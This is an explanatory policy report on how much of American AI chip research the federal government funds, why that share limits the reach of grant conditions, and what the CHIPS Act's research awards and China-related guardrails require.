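# Government funding of AI chip research and the reach of rules tied to that money

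## What are funding-conditioned rules, and why does the government's share of research matter to them?

Governments pay for much of the research at universities and public laboratories, and they usually attach terms to the money. A laboratory that takes a grant may have to disclose its foreign partners, stay out of joint projects with certain countries, or let an official read a paper before it goes to a journal. Terms like these are called funding-conditioned rules, and they bind only the people and organisations that accepted public money.

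That limit matters for AI chips because companies pay for so much of the research themselves. The US semiconductor industry spent $50 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2021, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2022 report *American Semiconductor Research*. A government worried about who learns to make advanced chips can write conditions into its awards, or it can use a law that applies to everyone. What the conditions can achieve depends on the public share, meaning the part of the research that a government pays for, and on how far each condition extends beyond the work the award funds.

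### Types of research, and who pays for them

Official statistics divide R&D into three types, and most countries take the definitions from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for statisticians from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of things, with no particular use in mind. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses and adds to knowledge from research and practice to create new or better products and processes.

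The manual's examples from nanotechnology are close to chip research. Observing how electrons move through graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as the voltage changes is basic research. Studying how to align and sort carbon nanotubes is applied research, and building a portable micro-factory out of modular parts is experimental development. The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp, and the same staff may do all three, so the OECD advises statisticians to classify each project separately, considering how soon and how widely its results might be used. Work that has become routine and is no longer novel doesn't count as R&D, so the figures exclude most of the cost of tooling up a factory.

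Scientists usually publish the results of basic research, though the OECD notes that national security occasionally prevents it. The owners of applied results may patent them or keep them secret. A rule against publishing therefore restricts a university group much more than a company that never meant to publish.

A funder pays for research and a performer carries it out, though many organisations do both. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's office for research statistics, tracks the two roles separately in *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026). US R&D across all fields came to an estimated $993 billion in 2024. Companies funded 75% of it and performed 77%, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). The federal government funded 19% and performed 8%, while universities funded 3% and performed 11%.

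| Type of R&D, all fields, 2024 | US total | Federal government paid for | Companies performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $145 billion | 40% | 32% |
| Applied research | $180 billion | 26% | 65% |
| Experimental development | $668 billion | about 12% | 91% |

The dollar totals come from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The 65% comes from a correction that NCSES (2026) issued in June; the original text said 6%. The 12% is approximate because it is calculated by subtracting federal spending on basic and applied research from the federal total. The federal share is more than two thirds lower in the bottom row than in the top row, and the bottom row accounts for two thirds of the money.

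Funding conditions apply to whoever performs the funded research. About 43% of federal research money goes to the government's own laboratories and to federally funded research centres, which companies, universities or non-profit bodies run on its behalf. Universities get about 31% and companies 19%. According to NCSES, federal money funds 52% of the research that universities perform and 5% of the research that companies perform. If the federal government put the same rule into every research award and applied it only to the work each award paid for, the rule would cover about half of university research and a twentieth of company research. The proportions for chip research are different, but American research in general has this imbalance.

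### The hardware in question

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the US government's tools for influencing AI, counts the computer hardware that makes AI possible as an AI technology in its own right. That hardware includes more than the processor. The chips that train and run today's large models are accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors, which do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. They depend on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The hardware also includes design software, because a chip with billions of transistors can't be laid out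 by hand.

Some possible successors to today's chips are much closer to market than others. Photonic chips move or process information with light instead of electric current. Neuromorphic chips copy some features of nerve cells, typically by computing only when a signal arrives. In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory, which saves the energy that ordinary chips use to move data back and forth. Two-dimensional materials, which are sheets one or a few atoms thick such as graphene or molybdenum disulphide, might allow smaller transistors than silicon does.

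Some chip companies, such as Nvidia and AMD, design chips but own no factories. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, these firms do about 55% of the private sector's chip R&D. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC make chips to other firms' designs. Intel, Samsung and Micron both design and make chips, and firms such as ASML and Applied Materials build the machines used to make them. A condition attached only to factory funding would therefore not apply to the design firms, which do more than half of private chip R&D, unless they also took some of that money.

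Funding for EUV lithography shifted from government to companies as the technology matured. By the same association's account, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for early work when many in the industry thought the idea infeasible. The research consortium Sematech worked on it with companies and universities for more than 15 years, although its public funding lasted only from 1988 to 1996. Companies including ASML, Intel, Samsung and TSMC then invested between $10 billion and $17 billion to make it commercially viable. As of 2022, only ASML, a Dutch firm, could supply it. Conditions on the DARPA money could have governed the early experiments, but not the companies' later investment, unless the conditions also applied to later work that used the results.

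### A condition and a law

American constitutional law distinguishes between attaching a condition to money and regulating people directly. The Supreme Court restated this distinction in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026). Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, said that prison officers had forcibly shaved his head, and he sued them under a statute that attaches religious-freedom conditions to federal money for state prisons. The prison system had accepted the money, but the officers had not signed any agreement. The Court held, six to three, that he could not sue them personally, because a funding condition binds only those who knowingly and voluntarily agree to it.

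The Constitution lets Congress regulate certain subjects, such as interstate commerce and counterfeiting, and those laws bind people whether or not they agree to them. Congress's power to spend is separate and includes no power to regulate, so a condition on spending works like a term in a contract. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court used this analogy to limit penalties to the kinds of liability a recipient had notice of when it took the money. The usual penalty for breaking a condition is losing the funding.

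Anyone can therefore escape a condition by turning down the money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court called this the normal recourse for a recipient who objects. Grove City College in Pennsylvania, for example, lost a case in 1984 over the sex-discrimination rules that come with federal education money, and then left the federal programmes to avoid those rules.

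*Landor* also affects who inside an organisation is liable for a breach. The majority's hypothetical examples included coaches at universities that take federal funds and doctors at practices that do. On that reasoning, a scientist whose employer accepts a chip grant does not become personally liable under its terms just by drawing a salary. The majority conceded that Congress could create that liability by making the funding depend on each employee signing a separate agreement with the federal government. As the majority described them, the dissenters thought this made the consent requirement an empty formality. They may be right, but a research award meant to hold people personally liable still has to require them to sign something.

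A funding condition needs more than the recipient's consent to be valid. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*, a guide for members of Congress, lists further requirements: clear notice, a connection between the condition and the purpose of the spending, no coercion, and no violation of another part of the Constitution. Congress may also punish theft or bribery that threatens federal funds, whether or not the culprit agreed to any conditions.

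General laws, unlike funding-conditioned rules, apply regardless of who paid for the research. An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, organisations or people. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts as an export under *§ 734.13 Export*. A publication restriction is any rule that forbids or delays publishing research, or requires official approval first.

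Publication restrictions may or may not depend on government funding. Fischer and colleagues describe secrecy orders, which the US patent office can impose on a patent application for an invention made in the country, regardless of who paid for the work. They also raise the possibility of requiring review before publication only for federally funded research.

### Share and reach

The reach of a rule is the share of all relevant research that it binds. If a funding-conditioned rule covers only the funded project, it reaches exactly as much research as the government pays for. But a condition can also apply to a researcher, a laboratory or a whole company, in which case the rule can bind research that the government didn't pay for.

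If a company spends $10 billion a year on R&D and $100 million of that comes from a government award, the public share is 1%. For the middle rows of the table, suppose also that the scientists on the funded project do $100 million of other work and that their division spends $1 billion in all.

| What the condition binds | Research it covers | Reach within the company |
|---|---|---|
| The funded project | $100 million | 1% |
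| The researchers on it, in all their work | $200 million | 2% |
| Their division | $1 billion | 10% |
| The whole company | $10 billion | 100% |

The gap widens across an industry. If two of five such companies each take a $100 million award, the government pays for 0.4% of the industry's research. A company-wide condition reaches 40% of that research, and a general law reaches all of it. A rule can also reach less than the public share. If it is attached to only one of the two awards and covers only the funded project, it reaches 0.2%.

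Courts have struck down some conditions that reach this far beyond the funded work. In the 2013 case, the Supreme Court recalled an earlier law that barred broadcasters with federal funding from airing editorials. The Court had found that law unconstitutional because a station that got 1% of its budget from the government could not editorialise at all, even with private money. It had upheld a rule on family-planning grants that bound only the funded projects and left the clinics free in their other work. The Court admitted that the line between the two kinds of rule is "hardly clear". These cases were about free speech, so they bear most directly on rules about publishing. They do not settle whether a government may make a company that accepts one award give up, say, joint research with a foreign firm in all its laboratories.

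Companies can also refuse the money, which limits the reach of these rules. The company in the example gets $100 million for accepting limits on $10 billion of research. If a company-wide rule would cost it more than the award is worth, in lost partners or abandoned projects, it will turn the award down, and the rule will cover none of its research. A project-level rule gives it much less reason to refuse, but the company can move sensitive work to a project it funds itself. A university that relies on the government for half its research is far less able to do either. The public share therefore matters even to rules that extend well beyond it, because it determines how much a recipient would lose by refusing.

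## How much of American chip research does the government pay for?

The federal government pays for 19% of all American R&D. Published figures for its share of chip research range from less than 0.2% to 13%. The lower figure comes from an official survey of companies and covers only the R&D they perform. The higher one comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group, which also counted research at universities and national laboratories, much of it in fields such as chemistry and mathematics. Funding conditions bind whoever performs the work, so the survey is the better guide to what those conditions can achieve inside chip companies. The SIA figure gives a rough idea of how much other research they could cover.

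### How the official survey works

NCSES and the Census Bureau run the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey every year. For 2023 they sampled 46,000 companies from a population of 1,157,000, according to NCSES's notes on the method. About 21,000 of those companies had reported R&D before. The Census Bureau always includes companies known to do a great deal of R&D, so the largest chip companies don't enter and leave the sample by chance. The law requires companies to answer, but 71% did so in 2023, and the statisticians gave their answers extra weight to make up for the rest.

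Each company reports how much R&D it performed in the United States and whether the money came from the company itself, the federal government, another company or some other body. There is no category for tax credits, so if a chip company spends $100 million of its own money on R&D and later receives a $10 million tax credit for it, the full $100 million counts as company money.

Foreign-owned companies report only what their American subsidiaries do, and they treat the parent as a separate company. Money that Samsung's headquarters sent to a Samsung laboratory in Texas would therefore count as funding from a foreign company. The survey leaves out universities, non-profits, companies with fewer than ten American employees, and federally funded research centres, which include most of the national laboratories.

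Every company gets one industry code, based on the business in which it does most of its American R&D. The code for semiconductors also covers other electronic components, such as circuit boards, capacitors and connectors. Companies that build chipmaking machinery have a separate code.

### Federal money inside chip companies

In 2021, about 660 companies in the semiconductor industry performed $47.4 billion of R&D in the United States. According to NCSES, the federal government paid for $81 million of it, or 0.17%. In 2022, the total rose to $49.3 billion and federal funding fell to $71 million, or 0.14%. The companies paid for 96% of the 2021 total, and nearly all the rest came from companies abroad. Machinery makers performed another $5.3 billion of R&D that year and paid for 97% of their own R&D.

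Federal figures this small depend on the answers of a few companies, so they could be wrong by a large percentage. Even if the true federal amount were ten times as large, it would still be less than 2% of the industry's R&D.

The federal government paid for about 53% of the R&D that aerospace companies performed in 2022, compared with about 4.6% for all American companies. A rule limited to federally funded work would therefore cover about half of aerospace companies' R&D, but about one dollar in 700 of chip companies' R&D.

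A rule that bound the whole company could cover far more, depending on which companies took the money. We can't tell from the total whether the $71 million in federal research money went to a few small contractors or to several of the largest chip firms. The sum is small enough that the industry as a whole could easily replace it, though an individual start-up might not be able to replace its share.

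In 2023, federal money paid for $32 billion of the $722 billion of R&D that American companies performed, or 4.4%, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Aerospace companies received $19 billion of the federal money. Makers of computers and electronic products received $2 billion. That group includes chip companies as well as makers of communications equipment and instruments. Even if chip companies had received all $2 billion, it would have equaled only about 4% of the R&D they performed in 2022.

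For U.S. companies in general, the federal share of R&D funding fell from about 11% in 2011 to about 4% in 2023, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis researchers cited in EconoTimes, *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026).

The federal government once paid for a much larger share of semiconductor R&D. It covered almost half from 1950 to 1970, according to a Council on Foreign Relations report cited in SIA's *Sparking Innovation* (2020). SIA adds that federal spending was still more than double private spending forty years before its own report, at $1 billion against $0.4 billion. That claim is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same report SIA gives federal and private spending as equal shares of GDP in 1978, and its consultants extrapolated the federal figures for every year before 2003. The growth of private spending, from about 0.02% of GDP in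 1978 to 0.19% in 2018, is better documented. Federal spending in 2018 was 0.03% of GDP, even on SIA's broad definition.

### How the trade group reached 13%

Figures in SIA's *Sparking Innovation* put the federal share of American chip research spending at 13%, counting research in related fields. No official list of federal chip research existed at the time, so SIA hired the consultancy Nathan Associates to compile one from the 2019 budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The consultants found $1.7 billion of what they called semiconductor-specific research and $4.3 billion of research in related fields, or $6 billion in all. SIA put private spending at nearly $40 billion, which brings the combined total to $46 billion.

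The 13% figure became better known through *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by SIA and the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The report credited the figure to SIA's earlier study, dated it to 2018 and compared it with a federal share of 22% across all sectors of the economy. It did not mention that most of the federal money in the calculation was for related fields.

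The appendices to Nathan Associates' *Sparking Innovation* (2020) list every programme that the consultants counted. A programme qualified if it supported research in science or engineering and had some link to electronics, computing, AI, nanotechnology or materials. It could also qualify if its research might *indirectly* advance any of these. The consultants therefore included the NSF's entire divisions of mathematics ($219 million), chemistry ($231 million) and physics ($267 million). They also included $283 million that the Energy Department spent on computing for nuclear weapons, and $13 million for a Defense Department programme called Social Simulation.

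Some of this research does matter to chips. The consultants put all $2.7 billion of the NSF money under related fields, including $112 million for its division of electrical, communications and cyber systems and $295 million for materials research. A university group would naturally seek money for a new kind of transistor from either of these. The related total is much too broad to measure chip research, but dropping it removes nearly all the university work.

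The narrower category, which the consultants labelled semiconductor-specific, totals $1,742 million. About $839 million of that came from the Energy Department's programme for advanced scientific computing, and most of the programme's share paid for something other than chip research. It includes $339 million for leadership computing facilities, which run supercomputers for scientists in many fields, and $84 million for networks. Supercomputer centres buy many chips, and some of the money may have helped suppliers develop better ones. Without the scientific computing, $903 million remains, nearly all of it from the Defense Department.

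| What counts as federally funded chip research | Federal money | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All programmes on the list, 2019 | $6,029 million | 13% |
| Semiconductor-specific programmes only | $1,742 million | 4% |
| The same, without scientific computing | $903 million | 2% |
| R&D performed by chip companies, 2021 | $81 million | 0.17% |

The shares in the first three rows all assume $40 billion of private spending, so most of the difference between 13% and 0.17% comes from deciding which federal programmes count as chip research. The $903 million in the third row includes work by universities and government laboratories, which the survey of companies in the last row leaves out. Defence contractors probably perform a good deal more of the $903 million. Its largest item is $510 million for a Defense Department effort to secure a supply of trustworthy chips, and a contractor that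 designs a chip for a missile appears in the survey under aerospace if it does most of its R&D there. Nathan Associates listed programmes but not recipients, so the exact split is unknown. The comparison is also approximate because the rows are two years apart.

Differences between estimates of private spending explain almost none of the gap. The growth rates that NCSES gives imply that chip companies performed about $35 billion of R&D in 2019, compared with SIA's figure of nearly $40 billion. Using $35 billion would raise SIA's 13% to about 15%.

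### A second 13%

The 13% that people usually compare with an average of 30% abroad is a different estimate, from Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues (2022) in *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership*, another joint report by BCG and SIA. They defined public investment as the sum of direct government funding of R&D, tax incentives and recently announced initiatives, and counted only what they called semiconductor-specific design and R&D.

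The 2020 calculation left out tax incentives, which Palma and colleagues included. If they had started from the same direct funding, adding tax relief would have brought their total well above 13%. They must have counted far less direct funding, and the two estimates match by coincidence.

Their chart divides the American 13% into parts of 5 and 8 percentage points. The 8 points are probably tax relief, since Palma and colleagues put the average American tax incentive for R&D at 9.5% across all industries. The 5 points are probably direct funding, since the semiconductor-specific programmes in the 2020 count came to about 4%. If so, direct funding was around 5% of American chip R&D, and most of the "public" share was tax that companies did not have to pay.

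Including ordinary tax credits in the public share overstates how much research existing grant conditions could cover, because a tax credit usually involves no award. An agency that makes a grant chooses the recipient and writes terms into an agreement about a particular project, whereas a company claims a general R&D credit on its tax return after doing research it chose itself. Congress could make a credit depend on staying out of certain partnerships, and a company would then have to weigh that condition against its tax saving, but an ordinary credit gives the government no such say over the research.

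### The 30% abroad

Palma and colleagues calculated the 30% for mainland China, Europe, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea together. Slides that SIA (2023) published later give the five shares as 45%, 28%, 24%, 21% and 20%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lobbying Group for U.S Semiconductor Industry*, China's share is the 45% and the others are between about 20% and 30%. The simple average of the five is slightly under 28%, so the 30% is presumably weighted toward places that do more R&D. Without China, the simple average is 23%, which is still 10 points above the American figure, compared with 17 points for the 30%.

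The 30% includes some items that are only loosely connected to paying for research. China's share reflects a five-year exemption from its 25% corporate income tax for chip design firms. The exemption begins when a qualifying company first makes a profit, and its value depends on the company's profit, not on its R&D spending. Taiwan's share includes $300 million over seven years to attract foreign companies' research centres. Japan's and South Korea's shares include broad programmes for telecommunications, green technology and AI.

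Palma and colleagues also counted plans that governments had announced but might not yet have paid for. If the American 13% consists of direct funding and tax relief, as the two parts suggest, it includes nothing for the CHIPS Act, which funds American chip factories and research. Congress passed the act in July 2022, about four months before the report came out. Counting announced plans abroad but not the largest American one would make the gap look wider than it was.

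The report gives only one line of sources for the calculation, including OECD accounts, government websites and SIA itself, so outsiders can't easily check it. In the accompanying slides, BCG and SIA's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022), BCG says it used data from its client and did not independently verify them. Other governments may well support chip research more generously than the US does, but how much more is uncertain.

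SIA has an obvious interest in a low American figure because it wants more government support for the industry. In its 2020 report, SIA asked Congress to triple semiconductor-specific research funding and double funding for related fields within five years. Palma and colleagues proposed $20 billion to $30 billion of public investment by 2030, including a tax incentive for chip design worth $15 billion to $20 billion. SIA still displays the 13% and 30% figures on a campaign page that calls for a stronger incentive.

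SIA's interest in more federal funding is a good reason to distrust the comparison with other countries, since a low figure at home and a high one abroad both help its case. But that interest does not explain why SIA used the broad count in 2020, which put the federal share at 13%. Leaving out related fields would have lowered the share to 4%. SIA did leave those fields out when it said that companies spend 23 times as much on chip research as the government does, so quoting the 13% and the factor of 23 together mixes two definitions of federal spending.

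### Research that comes before development

Experimental development, such as designing next year's processor or getting a new manufacturing process to run reliably, made up 90% of the R&D that semiconductor companies performed in 2021. The other 10%, about $4.7 billion, went to basic and applied research. For makers of chip machinery, experimental development made up 75%.

Federal funding is much larger relative to that $4.7 billion than to the whole $47 billion, so the government's share of chip research is probably several times its share of chip R&D as a whole. If the $903 million from the narrowest federal count is added to the $4.7 billion, the government paid for about 16% of the total. With all the semiconductor-specific programmes included, its share is 27%. Both shares are rough because they combine 2019 budgets with a 2021 survey and include some Defense Department money that paid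 for development. They also leave out the NSF's contribution, which would raise them.

BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that a new technique takes about 10 to 15 years to get from a research paper to large-scale manufacturing. A condition on funding for early research could influence products that far ahead, but it would have little effect on the chips companies are designing now.

Federal money matters most at universities, which answer a separate survey, most recently NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey 2024*. In 2023 the federal government paid for 55% of university R&D, close to the 52% in NCSES's national totals. That average covers all fields, including medicine, and the share in electrical engineering departments may be higher or lower. If it is anywhere near the average, a rule attached to federal grants would cover a share of their research hundreds of times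 as large as the share it would cover at chip companies. These figures don't show who funded particular published papers on new hardware, since one paper can have several funders.

### What the figures miss

The survey gives each company one industry code, so chip work at a company that mostly does other R&D is counted under another industry. Amazon's cloud business, for example, designs its own Graviton processors, and Palma and colleagues describe companies like it as a growing presence in chip design. NCSES warns that software publishers and research-services firms may also do semiconductor R&D. Companies that sell chip design software could easily be classified as software publishers.

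Cloud companies fund their chip work largely from their own revenue, so including it would probably lower the federal share of chip research done in companies even further. Including government laboratories and universities would raise the national share, as it did in SIA's count. The semiconductor code also includes work unrelated to AI, from connectors to the chips in washing machines. Neither the survey nor SIA's count separates the processors and memory that AI systems need from everything else, so the federal share of AI chip research could differ from all of these figures.

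The survey figures are also several years old. The 2022 data miss most of the growth in spending on AI chips since OpenAI released ChatGPT that year. Semiconductor companies spent 20% of their sales revenue on R&D in 2021 and almost 26% in 2023, according to NCSES. Those figures are not fully comparable, because in 2023 several companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the survey's definition of R&D, and NCSES did not revise the earlier totals.

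In October 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent for up to $389 million in CHIPS Act research awards to four companies, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). The full amount is more than five times what the whole industry received from the federal government for R&D in 2022. Even if the companies spent it all in one year, the federal share of the industry's R&D would be less than 1% at 2022 spending levels.

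## What does CHIPS Act research money buy, and what does it forbid?

The CHIPS Act set aside $11 billion for chip research and $39 billion for factories and equipment. Its limits on expanding in China and working with Chinese partners apply to companies that take the factory money. By statute, companies that take only research money accept narrower terms, mainly about the inventions it funds. Several of the largest manufacturers of AI chips have taken factory awards, but the leading designers, including Nvidia and AMD, appear to have taken neither factory nor research money.

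### Where the $11 billion went

Congress intended the research money to support four programmes, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The largest was the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium in which companies, universities and federal agencies would do research and build prototypes together. The others were a packaging programme, measurement research at NIST, and up to three manufacturing institutes. The Commerce Department, which runs all four, has since cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion.

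| Programme | Original commitment | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | $7.4 billion to Natcast | Commerce cancelled the award in August 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University | Commerce had ended one award and was undecided about the other two |
| Manufacturing institute | $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation | Commerce ended the award in December 2025 |
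| NIST's own research | 65 projects, with $347 million spent by December 2025 | One project had finished and 64 were continuing |

Natcast was a non-profit created to run the center. Commerce had recruited a selection committee, which chose the board members who formed Natcast. Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions. Paying members could have used its laboratories, applied for funding and joined collaborative research. Natcast also promised $825 million to NY Creates, another non-profit, for a shared EUV lithography laboratory.

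In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its creation had been illegal and that the agreement was void. Federal law forbids agencies to set up a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Justice Department lawyers had advised that Natcast complied, but they changed their view after finding errors in their reasoning. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64 million had gone on closing costs such as leases. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were also lost because of the change.

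Commerce now intends to run the center itself, under a charter it published in April 2026. In May, its officials told GAO that they had not yet engaged with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the NSF, all of which are supposed to take part. By GAO's count, Commerce had spent $507 million, or about 5% of the $11 billion, and more than two thirds of the money spent went to NIST's internal projects.

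With the center's 200 members sharing laboratories, Commerce could have set common funding conditions for a good deal of joint research through one organisation. Now that the center has closed, the department has to negotiate with companies one at a time.

### Awards to individual companies

In September 2025, Commerce invited companies to apply directly for the research money and said it might ask for a return, such as shares, royalties or licences to intellectual property. By the time of GAO's audit, it had made three final awards under this approach, totalling $900 million. SandboxAQ received $500 million to use AI to look for new chipmaking materials, I-Pulse received $250 million for silicon-carbide chips that can survive harsh environments, and xLight received $150 million for a new light source for EUV lithography. Commerce had also announced nine preliminary awards for quantum computing,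 worth about $2 billion.

The awards most directly concerned with AI hardware came on July 29, 2026, when the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million.

| Company | Up to | What it will develop |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical connections built in beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of memory for AI |
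| Multibeam | $140 million | Packaging that stacks and connects several chips |
| Extropic | $75 million | Chips that use random heat fluctuations to compute |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating layers for chip wiring and packaging |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Systems that detect counterfeit or malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Base materials for the lasers and light detectors that connect AI chips |

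Commerce still has to examine each company with a letter of intent before signing a final award. It signed the GlobalFoundries award on December 9, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026).

The $389 million that Commerce offered to four companies in October is for power electronics, including devices, modules and materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). These chips convert and deliver electricity rather than do AI computation, but some will go into AI data centres. One of the four, Vertical Semiconductor, could receive up to $73 million for gallium nitride transistors, which it plans to demonstrate in a 2.5-megawatt AI rack that wastes 30% less energy, according to Semiconductor Today's *Vertical Semiconductor gains $73m in US CHIPS Act funding*.

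In November, Commerce finalized an award of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). If Diraq was one of the nine quantum companies, the final and preliminary awards under the new approach total about $4.2 billion. About $1 billion of that is for AI-relevant hardware, counting xLight and every July company except OBSIDIA, or about $1.5 billion if SandboxAQ's work on materials is included.

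These awards are small for the industry as a whole. Spread over five years, $4.2 billion would equal less than 2% of chip companies' 2022 R&D spending each year. The money matters much more to a start-up like Vertical Semiconductor, whose award could be more than six times the $11 million it raised in its first big funding round. A company in that position would probably accept strict conditions that Intel or Nvidia would refuse.

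In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, written for the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, Cytera (2026) welcomes the shift from factories to bottlenecks such as memory and optical connections. Cytera argues that modest sums can attract private investment there without permanent state ownership. But Commerce is taking shares in each of the July companies and has announced no date for selling them.

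### The limit on expanding in China

Factory awards carry two guardrails. One limits new manufacturing capacity in countries of concern, and the other limits joint research and technology licensing.

Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, each company must sign an agreement by the date of its award. For ten years from that date, the company may not make any significant transaction that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in China or another country of concern. Those countries also include Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Commerce can add others. Each agreement defines what counts as a significant transaction.

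Commerce filled in other details in a final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (Federal Register, 2023). An expansion is material if the company adds cleanroom or other physical space that increases a factory's capacity by more than 5%. Companies had asked for a higher threshold, but Commerce refused. They can still upgrade equipment in their existing space if they comply with export controls.

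The main exceptions are for older chips, which the act calls legacy semiconductors. For processors and other logic chips, this means the 28-nanometre generation or older, well behind current AI accelerators. A company can keep running its existing legacy factories in China. It can also build new ones if at least 85% of their output, by value, ends up in products used in the host country. High-bandwidth memory doesn't qualify as legacy because its stacked chips are connected by wires that run through the silicon, and Commerce excluded chips packaged that way.

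The limit also binds the rest of the company's affiliated group, which generally means companies linked by at least 80% ownership. Enforcement follows a set sequence:

1. The company notifies Commerce of a planned expansion in a country of concern, even if it thinks an exception applies.
2. Commerce has 90 days to decide whether the plan would break the agreement.
3. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan.
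4. If the company fails to do so, Commerce must recover the full award, unless the two sides agree on measures to reduce the security risk.

Commerce estimated that the limit would affect fewer than ten companies, since few potential applicants had factories in the countries concerned. It also expected violations to be easy to spot. A new production line takes years to build and needs expensive machines, and the trade press follows such projects closely.

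### The limit on joint research

Commerce must also recover the full award if a recipient knowingly does joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or licenses technology to or from one, in a field that Commerce has said raises national security concerns. This condition is called the technology clawback.

Foreign entities of concern include terrorist groups and organisations under US sanctions. The U.S. Code also includes any foreign entity owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a listed government. This much broader category, which takes in ordinary Chinese companies and universities, matters most for chip research. Commerce also counts a company elsewhere if such entities together hold at least 25% of its voting shares. For individuals, location matters as well as nationality. A Chinese engineer working lawfully in the United States or South Korea is not a foreign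 entity of concern because of their nationality, but giving that engineer controlled technology in the United States could be a deemed export.

The Commerce Department has said the restricted fields can reasonably be read to include any work that would need an export licence. They also include work on chips that Commerce lists as critical to national security, such as those hardened against radiation.

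The Code of Federal Regulations' *Joint research* defines joint research as any R&D that two or more parties undertake together. SIA, a trade group, objected in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that Commerce's first draft of the rule would catch ordinary business such as patent licensing and work on technical standards. Commerce then exempted both, the first on the grounds that patents are already public documents. It also exempted research within a corporate group, customer support, and the exchanges needed to have chips packaged in China or to agree on the design of a product for sale. Sharing trade secrets and know-how can still trigger the clawback.

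Chemical suppliers and chip machinery makers often test their products together, and companies asked Commerce to allow this work with foreign entities of concern. Commerce refused because the results could help countries of concern make advanced chips for their armed forces.

Commerce also refused an exception for fundamental research and published information, reasoning that partners can learn more by working together than from the published information they started with. Export controls, by contrast, generally exclude research intended for open publication if the researchers have accepted no restrictions on it. Suppose a recipient and a university in Beijing jointly study a new kind of transistor and publish everything they learn. Export controls might not apply, but the recipient could still lose its award if the work is in a restricted field.

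Commerce said it meant the clawback to be broader than US export controls (the EAR). The clawback applies even when a recipient's laboratory abroad uses technology those controls don't cover. It extends to research the company pays for itself, anywhere in the world, but forbids only certain partnerships and licences within that research. It doesn't require the company to get its papers approved before publication.

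The clawback lasts for the term of the award, which may be longer or shorter than ten years. Commerce proposed ten years for both guardrails but dropped that after companies pointed out that the act sets a different length for each. Joint projects already under way when Commerce named the restricted fields can continue if the company lists them in its agreement, although Commerce may require the company to end one before receiving an award.

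By itself, the technology clawback binds only the legal entity that receives the money. A parent company could have a subsidiary take the award while the parent does the forbidden research. To prevent this, Commerce adds terms under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional conditions on certain joint research or technology licensing*. These cover any company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. TSMC's research in Taiwan could therefore put its Arizona subsidiary's award at risk. Commerce has more discretion in these cases, and can take back only part of the award or negotiate safeguards instead.

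Forbidden research would be harder to detect than a forbidden factory, since two laboratories can work together without building anything. The penalty is also limited, so a company that valued a Chinese partnership more than its award could break the condition and repay the money with interest. Commerce expects this to be rare, partly because it would damage the company's reputation.

### What research awards require

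The guardrails in the statute don't apply to research awards. Both clawbacks are in the section of the act that funds facilities and equipment, and they take back money awarded under it. The regulatory bans on expansion (eCFR, *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*) and research (Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibition on certain joint research or technology licensing*, 2023) likewise apply to companies with an award under that section.

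Which guardrails apply depends on the section of the Act that supplies the money. The facilities programme can pay for buildings and equipment used in chip R&D as well as for factories, and a company that took such an R&D award would accept both guardrails.

Research programmes have their own section of the U.S. Code, *Advanced microelectronics research and development*. It requires agencies to develop two policies for the intellectual property that their funding produces. One must require production in the United States "to the extent possible", and the other must keep the intellectual property under American control to protect it from foreign adversaries. A separate provision bars foreign entities of concern from receiving any of the money.

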